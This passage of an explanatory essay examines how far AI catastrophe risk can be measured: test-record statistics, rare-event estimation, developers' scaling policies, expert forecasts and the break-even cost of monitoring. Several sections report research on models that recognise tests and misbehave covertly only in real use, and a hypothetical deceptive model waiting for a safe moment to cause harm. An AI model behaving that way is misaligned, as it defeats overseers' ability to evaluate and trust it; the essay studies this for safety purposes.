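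These examples suggest that P(X | not A) should be roughly the probability a person would have given X without the safety argument. People disagree about that probability for AI. Somebody who starts at 10% and hears a safety argument with a 1% chance of being flawed cannot reasonably go below 0.1%. Somebody who starts at one in a million ends up at one in a hundred million if the argument, when sound, leaves essentially no risk. So an argument that is enough for the second person could fall far short for the first.

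The formula is therefore better at exposing overconfidence than at producing a probability. Guesses can still be useful, however. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, observes that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice.

A second, independent argument would help more than a refinement of the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments about AI tend to share assumptions. They also have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence for collider safety, because there is no long natural record of superintelligent systems coexisting with people. Researchers can, however, test the systems they have.

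### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% confidence level, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty sets of n runs would contain no failures.

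Ten thousand clean runs therefore leave an upper bound of 0.03% per run. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so at ten million runs a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 3,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million clean runs.

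Whether this is good enough depends on how harmful the failure is. Three thousand rude replies a day would be a nuisance, but a single set of usable instructions for causing a pandemic might be intolerable.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should change someone's mind about how often a model fails. On a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times more likely if the model fails 0.5% of the time than if it fails 1% of the time, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, and a clean result is practically worthless for distinguishing a rate of one in 100,000 from half that. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic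 ones.

Better tests can make up for some of this. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, in which people actively try to make a model misbehave, that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 0.1% case. But Kaur invented these success rates for illustration. To measure them for loss of control, researchers would need models they already knew to be dangerous in that way, and models they make dangerous on purpose may be easier to catch than ones that become dangerous by accident.

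### When the model can tell that it is a test

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but users will ask for things that testers never thought of, and some will work hard to get round the safeguards. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

A model that recognises tests creates a worse problem, because it may behave well only when somebody is checking. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they inserted reasoning about being tested.

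The evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and work by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, recommends that anyone basing a safety claim on a benchmark specify which kind of awareness they measured.

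Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and would misbehave only when it believes it is in real use. Then only about 100 of 10,000 clean test runs are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. At ten million real runs a day, that means up to 300,000 failures a day instead of 3,000.

More testing may not help either. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, the combined results can show only how it behaves under that strategy. A million clean runs could then all reflect the same decision.

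### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Some researchers are trying to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for one to occur. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety research group, describes this aim. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. A detector might class a proposal as catastrophic only if 20 of the model's internal features are active together, each of which is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and researchers can calculate it without finding a catastrophic input.

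The method might also expose a deceptive model. A model waiting for a safe moment to cause harm could pass every test, but it would probably have some small chance of misjudging the moment, which would give it a higher estimated probability of catastrophe than an honest model.

However, the 10⁻⁴⁰ estimate depends on the assumption that the features are independent. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the 20 features shared a common cause and were all active together 1% of the time, the total probability that all 20 were active would be one in a hundred million. This calculation again uses Ord and colleagues' formula. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges that it does not yet know how to build the catastrophe detector.

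Its early methods did not beat importance sampling, an older technique that Wu and Hilton (2024) tested in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million probability in the real model and a one-in-ten probability in an altered copy. Researchers sample from the copy and count each occurrence as 0.00001 of an event, the ratio of the two probabilities. If the output occurs 100 times in 1,000 samples, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Sampling from the real model instead would take several million samples.

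*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a later paper from the Alignment Research Center, presents a method that does beat ordinary sampling. The method calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. In some cases it can estimate, to within 30%, probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could reach with similar computing power. But it works on untrained networks, whose weights are random. According to the organisation's *AlgZoo*, even matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough for one trained network with only 432 parameters.

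Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a more practical approach. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a set of queries was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model nearly always refused. They could often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, without the model having to produce the answer. They then used the ten queries most likely to produce a harmful answer to fit a line showing how the highest probability rises with the number of queries, and extended the line to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of queries.

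When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Their forecasts of the most dangerous query were too low in 34% of cases, and forecasts that are too low can give a developer false confidence. They checked the method on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, but real deployments run to billions of queries. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so the method does not account for a model that recognises tests.

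Later work has estimated the probabilities of rarer events. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that testing a model once on each request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked each one once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. By sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

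Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by adjusting the model's weights until the rare event became common. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. They used models that are tiny by current standards, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so much sampling. In October, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, presented a method that doesn't alter the model. It repeatedly reallocates samples to half-finished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

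This rapid progress makes the rule of three less of a barrier for failures that people can define precisely. But someone still has to estimate how likely a given output is to lead to catastrophe, and researchers can't search for a gradual loss of human control the way they can search for a specific output.

### Developers' rules for what they cannot exclude

Companies have to decide whether to release models before any of this is settled. Some now treat being unable to rule out a danger as a reason to act.

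Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. Under the version in force in May 2025, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from those levels. Otherwise it had to apply the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

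In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its test results had become too hard to interpret for it to confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 added classifiers that screen conversations for weapons-related content, and security measures against theft of the model. Anthropic could remove the protections if further testing showed that they were unnecessary.

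OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Since then the evidence has become more ambiguous. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it said its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The same month, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but reported that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder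 and more subjective.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires a public risk report every three to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure.

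The risk reports rate the danger but do not claim to rule it out. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called it "very unlikely" that the company had failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

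Each of these verdicts rests on an argument that could be flawed, and one has already needed correcting. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the August document revealed this gap in filtering and downgraded the company's February verdict. No test of how well the classifiers worked would have found the problem, because they were not running.

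### Can a developer ever satisfy such a rule?

One objection is that nobody can completely rule out a danger. The upper bound given by the rule of three never reaches zero, and any argument might contain a mistake. Taken literally, a rule that requires safeguards until a developer has excluded the danger would therefore require them forever. Such a rule could also be wasteful. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, acknowledges that its cautious bounds might lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. Even with these bounds, a certified system might fail more often than its certificate allows, and the paper urges regulators to accept this chance explicitly.

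But the rule does not have to demand certainty. Anthropic's version required a model to be *sufficiently* far from the threshold, and the company decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a few months before Opus 4, met that standard. The rule mainly shifts the burden of proof. The developer has to show that a model is safe enough to go without safeguards, whereas critics would otherwise have to show that it is dangerous before anyone added them. This seems fair, because the developer has the model, the test results and the money to do more tests.

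The phrase "sufficiently far" leaves a lot of room for judgement, so the reply works best if the developer says in advance how much risk is tolerable and what evidence would be enough. Ord and colleagues accept that some doubt about an argument always remains, and ask only that the resulting risk be small enough given the stakes.

The burden of proving that risk is low has also become harder to meet. If Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that biological risk is low, its most capable models may need safeguards indefinitely. That is tolerable when the safeguards are classifiers that use moderately more computing power and occasionally block a legitimate question. It would be much less tolerable if the default were to stop building models, because uncertainty alone would be enough to stop development permanently.

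Someone also has to judge whether the burden of proof has been met. Anthropic wrote its rule, decided whether its own models satisfied it, and then rewrote it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern it, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This gives people outside the company more chance to find flaws in its arguments, but they cannot make it hold back a model.

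## How far can estimates of the probability be trusted?

Arguments and tests do not settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, so anyone who wants a number has to ask people for their judgement. Several organisations have done so, and the answers range from zero to near certainty.

### The estimates so far

The most elaborate attempt at such an estimate was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the two groups exchanged arguments for four months and had incentives to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's views much.

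In spring 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. That autumn AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In February 2026 the organisers of a Summit on Existential Security polled their guests, leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The newest panel figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026.

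| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| April–May 2023 | 11 people concerned about AI | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median 20% |
| April–May 2023 | 11 sceptics | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median 0.12% |
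| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or something similarly bad within 100 years | Mean 14.4% |
| February 2026 | 59 summit guests | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, whatever the cause | Median 25% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | By 2100, an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030, 10% if rapidly |
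| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |

The individual estimates behind the medians vary widely. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, and seven participants gave exactly zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule. The summit guests' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, gave his personal estimate while backing a colleague who had resigned in protest. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports it alongside the view of Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes AI-driven cyberattacks seriously but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Other estimates are much higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date,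 from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

Averaging these estimates into a single number would be misleading because the people in the table were estimating different things. Extinction is much harder to bring about than the death of a tenth of humanity, and permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone. One summit guest put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Some studies use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts gave more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years to each of 18 kinds of AI risk, but a financial loss of $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause, was enough to count.

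The samples differ just as much. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk have already decided that the risk deserves their time. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that the 2023 groups were chosen because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned group, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Their medians show how far apart two hand-picked groups can be, but don't indicate what experts in general think. Averaging the medians of 20% and 0.12% gives a figure that doesn't represent anyone in the study, whether one uses the arithmetic mean (about 10%) or the geometric mean (about 1.5%), which many forecasters prefer for numbers of very different sizes.

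The AI Impacts survey has the broadest sample, but critics worry that researchers with strong views were more likely to answer it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction also ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version of the question.

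A forecast also includes a guess about how people will respond. Some LEAP forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates therefore depend on someone noticing the smaller disasters and acting on them, so they can't be used to show that monitoring is unnecessary.

### How wording changes the answer

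The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the survey asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave AI a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave the chance as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

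The format and the examples changed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The lower answer is also not necessarily the better one. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), percentages are awkward for probabilities below 1% because they need decimals, but "1 in X" can also mislead, since some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is more likely than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the bigger number. The result does show that most of these people had no settled opinion for a survey to measure.

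One of the institute's employees expects wording to have less effect on experts, because most had already formed a view, and on superforecasters, because they are used to thinking in probabilities. But even if wording affected experts a thousand times less than it affected the graduates, it could still turn 3% into 0.005%. The tournament's reading material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have drawn people towards that figure.

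### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, or to companies using forecasts privately. But they hold that a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, so its probabilities need a basis that a sceptic could accept.

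Probabilities are usually estimated from past frequency. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. No past events resemble human extinction by AI closely enough to serve as its reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

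A good theory can sometimes replace missing data. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, which lets them extrapolate to the large ones. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

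That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor found ordinary speculation in the reasons that the tournament's participants wrote down. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often go into AI research believing that AI can change the world, and people who fear AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting it. Officials turn the figures back into vague impressions anyway. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* similarly notes that people at the laboratories may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, although most people would refuse to board a plane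 with a 10% chance of crashing.

### Could a track record expose exaggeration?

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a prediction but has usually been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that an ordinary track record would not reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

Two forecasters, F and G, predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%. F is clearly the better forecaster. How many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that their scores show this?

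Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and all others are negative. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and F estimates that chance correctly while G puts it at one in a hundred. If the event doesn't occur, F scores ln(0.999999), or about −0.000001, and G scores ln(0.99), or about −0.01. G loses only about a hundredth of a point for overestimating the probability by a factor of 10,000.

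The calculation then goes like this:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred.
2. On those events, F's average lead is of the order of 0.01 points.
3. Over all events, the lead is therefore of the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 points per forecast.
4. Luck makes the scores vary far more than this. Their variance is roughly 0.1, so an average over N forecasts is typically off by √(0.1 ÷ N).
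5. This error equals F's lead when N is ten million. For the error to be much smaller than the lead, N has to be around a hundred million.

Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, F's lead is smaller still and the number rises to about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

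The conclusion is too strong. F and G predict different events, most of them not rare, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference on the rare ones. A better test would use only rare events. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were correct, the chance of none happening would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is the rule of three again, and 300 forecasts are enough to show that G's estimates are too high.

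*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares expert forecasts with outcomes on a small scale. It adds up the probabilities that experts had given to biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The total implied 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. That hints that the experts overestimated the risk, but even if 2.75 were the right expectation, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no more than one attack.

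The better objection is that success at this test might not carry over to AI. A person who judges the risk of plane crashes and biological attacks well could still be bad at judging superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, with the example of a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The lack of a reference class makes it hard to tell whether a forecaster's record is relevant, as well as hard to make the forecast itself.

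They add that scoring rules encourage high estimates, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. A forecaster who cannot decide between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the top of the range. If the two figures are equally plausible, 0.5% is also the probability to use in a decision, so the high estimate is not really a bias. For the same reason, a small chance of a flawed argument can dominate the total in Ord and colleagues' formula.

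### Estimating the steps separately

Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that the steps leading to extinction by AI have precedents, even if extinction by AI itself may not. People would have to develop AI more capable than they are, fail to align it with human goals, and die out after it displaced them. For the first step, Tokson cites chess, Go and the other domains where machines already outperform people. For the second, he cites existing failures of alignment, such as a system that was supposed to sort data quickly and learned to delete it instead. For the third, he cites the species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI.

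This makes the disagreement easier to locate. Two people with very different totals may find that they agree about the technology and disagree only about alignment. But the total is still imprecise. Suppose someone estimates the steps at 30%, 20% and 10%, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The product is 0.6%. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the total could be anything from about 0.02% to 16%, a range wider than the gap between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters.

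The last step is the hardest to estimate from precedent. Humans exterminated the dodo, but pigeons thrive in large cities, and a forecaster cannot tell from history which of the two humanity would resemble.

Tokson also relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. The share who do ranges from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on how the question is asked, so the claim is true at best for one wording. He does not need a precise figure, however, because he thinks regulators may act on serious risks they can't quantify. That precautionary argument has to be assessed separately.

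### Hickman's defence of forecasting

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament paper and later worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the estimates without claiming that they are accurate. She says that everyone makes predictions about AI, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they call the risk negligible or say that restrictions would increase it, and that putting numbers on such predictions makes them clear enough to discuss.

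She imagines one person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

The example works even better than Hickman intended, because the first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it happens, implies a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the one-in-a-million figure they started with. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had said only "very unlikely" and "more worried now".

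Hickman also values forecasts for how they change. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

Those forecasters could follow the build-up week by week and soon learned whether they were right. Still, the idea may carry over to AI in a weaker form. If the same panel answers the same question every year and its errors stay roughly constant, a rise in its estimates may mean something even when nobody trusts the level. LEAP has begun to do this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists returned for the first time to a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by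 2040. But a rise could instead reflect a change of mood. The resignation that Hubinger was responding to produced a post with more than 150 million views, and a survey taken that week might have measured mostly reactions to the post.

### Too low as well as too high

If the estimates are unreliable, they may be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but set it aside because, in their view, people who cite high estimates to justify restricting AI should have to defend them. That argument is fair in a debate about restriction, but it doesn't support citing a low estimate as a reason not to look for danger at all.

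The tournament now provides a partial test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are known. Four were about AI progress, and AI did better on all of them than most participants expected. Three concerned benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It did so in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The same general improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are not independent surprises.

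Forecasters who underestimated AI progress now have a reason to raise their risk estimates if those were low because powerful AI seemed far away, but not if they were low because powerful AI seemed easy to control. The LEAP figures suggest how large the increase might be, since the median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

Forecasters also sometimes overestimate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

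The results so far do not favour either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate. On these 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, though on AI the superforecasters did worse. The institute found no significant correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimate of any long-term risk, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* favours the superforecasters too, partly because participants with low estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting what the others would say. Both were written before the questions resolved. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030.

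### Catastrophes nobody has thought of

*Dark Speculation* raises the more basic objection that people cannot list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI. They also tend to imagine future disasters as similar to past ones, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. With a new drug, by contrast, a regulator may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to test for it and how much harm it does.

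This matters most for estimates that add up separate routes to catastrophe. Even a careful estimate of the risk from RAND's nuclear, biological and geoengineering routes would leave out every route that RAND did not consider, so the total is better read as a minimum. A person can avoid this problem by directly estimating the probability of extinction by AI through any route, as the tournament's participants did, but then nobody can check how much the estimate allows for unknown routes, or why.

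The paper proposes lengthening the list of scenarios. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, so that nobody judges the likelihood of a scenario they invented. The teams then repeat the process. The paper bases this process on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning.

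According to the paper, such detail should temper excessive fear as well as complacency, because a bad story is easier to recognise when somebody has to spell it out. But detail could also have the opposite effect. In the 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, even though it can't be. The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers estimate what an attack would cost, which is easier than estimating how likely it is.

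### Policies that do not depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments respond to the risk with policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also want policymakers to respond faster to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to make extinction more probable.

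Some monitoring passes this test easily. A register of AI incidents would help hospitals and banks avoid ordinary failures even if AI could never threaten humanity. An evaluation of whether a model can copy itself to another company's servers has fewer everyday uses, although it might interest people who work in computer security. Monitoring that is useful only for detecting a catastrophe fails the test, because it would be a waste of money if the risk were negligible. Its supporters have to argue that the risk is not negligible, or at least that it is not known to be.

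A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader was happy to look for policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also help if the risk is high.

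## When is monitoring worth its cost?

People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can still ask how likely it would have to be for monitoring to be worth its cost. This threshold is called the break-even probability. If it were 0.1%, someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and someone who put it at 10% would both have reason to monitor, and they wouldn't need to resolve their disagreement first.

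### The break-even formula

The calculation needs seven quantities:

- p, the probability that a catastrophe comes in a given year if nobody monitors
- L, the loss it would cause
- d, the chance that monitoring gives a warning in time when a catastrophe is on its way
- m, the share of the loss that people avert by acting on the warning
- c, the yearly cost of monitoring
- f, the chance of a false alarm in a year when no catastrophe is on its way
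- C, the cost of responding to an alarm, true or false

Monitoring helps only if a catastrophe is coming, the warning arrives in time and the response works, so its expected benefit is pdmL. Its cost is c every year, plus C whenever there is an alarm. True alarms have a probability of pd and false ones a probability of (1 − p)f. Monitoring therefore breaks even when

pdmL = c + pdC + (1 − p)fC.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

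p(dmL − dC + fC) = c + fC,

and so the break-even probability is

p* = (c + fC) / (dmL − (d − f)C).

The following figures are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose the loss is $10 trillion, somewhat less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Monitoring costs $200 million a year and has a 30% chance of giving a warning in time, and acting on the warning averts a tenth of the loss. The chance of a false alarm is 2% a year, and responding to any alarm costs $1 billion. Then, in billions of dollars,

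p* = (0.2 + 0.02 × 1) / (0.3 × 0.1 × 10,000 − 0.28 × 1) = 0.22 / 299.72 ≈ 0.07%.

Monitoring is worth its cost if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above roughly one in 1,400, even though it misses 70% of catastrophes and prevents only a tenth of the damage from the rest.

By comparison, suppose a restriction costs $100 billion a year in lost benefits and averts half of the $10 trillion loss, even without a warning. It breaks even at a yearly risk of 2%, where p × 0.5 × $10 trillion equals $100 billion. On these figures, someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.5% should pay for monitoring and oppose the restriction, while someone who puts it at 5% should want the restriction.

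Most forecasts cover the rest of the century, so they have to be converted to annual probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.04% a year, and superforecasters gave 0.38%, or about 0.005% a year. Both are below the 0.07% a year at which monitoring breaks even. But that threshold assumes a loss of $10 trillion, which is far too low for extinction. The economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Even at $125,000 a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $1,000 trillion, a hundred times the original figure. That cuts the break-even probability to about 0.0007% a year, well below both forecasts. The case for monitoring then depends mostly on the size of the loss, which is what critics of expected-value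 reasoning distrust.

### A warning that nobody can use

The cost of responding to alarms can matter much more than the monitoring programme's budget. If a response costs $100 billion instead of $1 billion, and nothing else changes, the break-even probability rises from 0.07% to about 0.8%. False alarms would then cost an average of $2 billion a year, ten times as much as the monitoring.

If monitoring never gives a warning in time, d is zero and the formula returns a break-even probability of 1,100%. If acting on the warning averts nothing, m is zero and the result is negative. Since a probability must lie between 0 and 100%, both results mean that the programme would not be worth its cost however likely the danger, because it would avert no harm.

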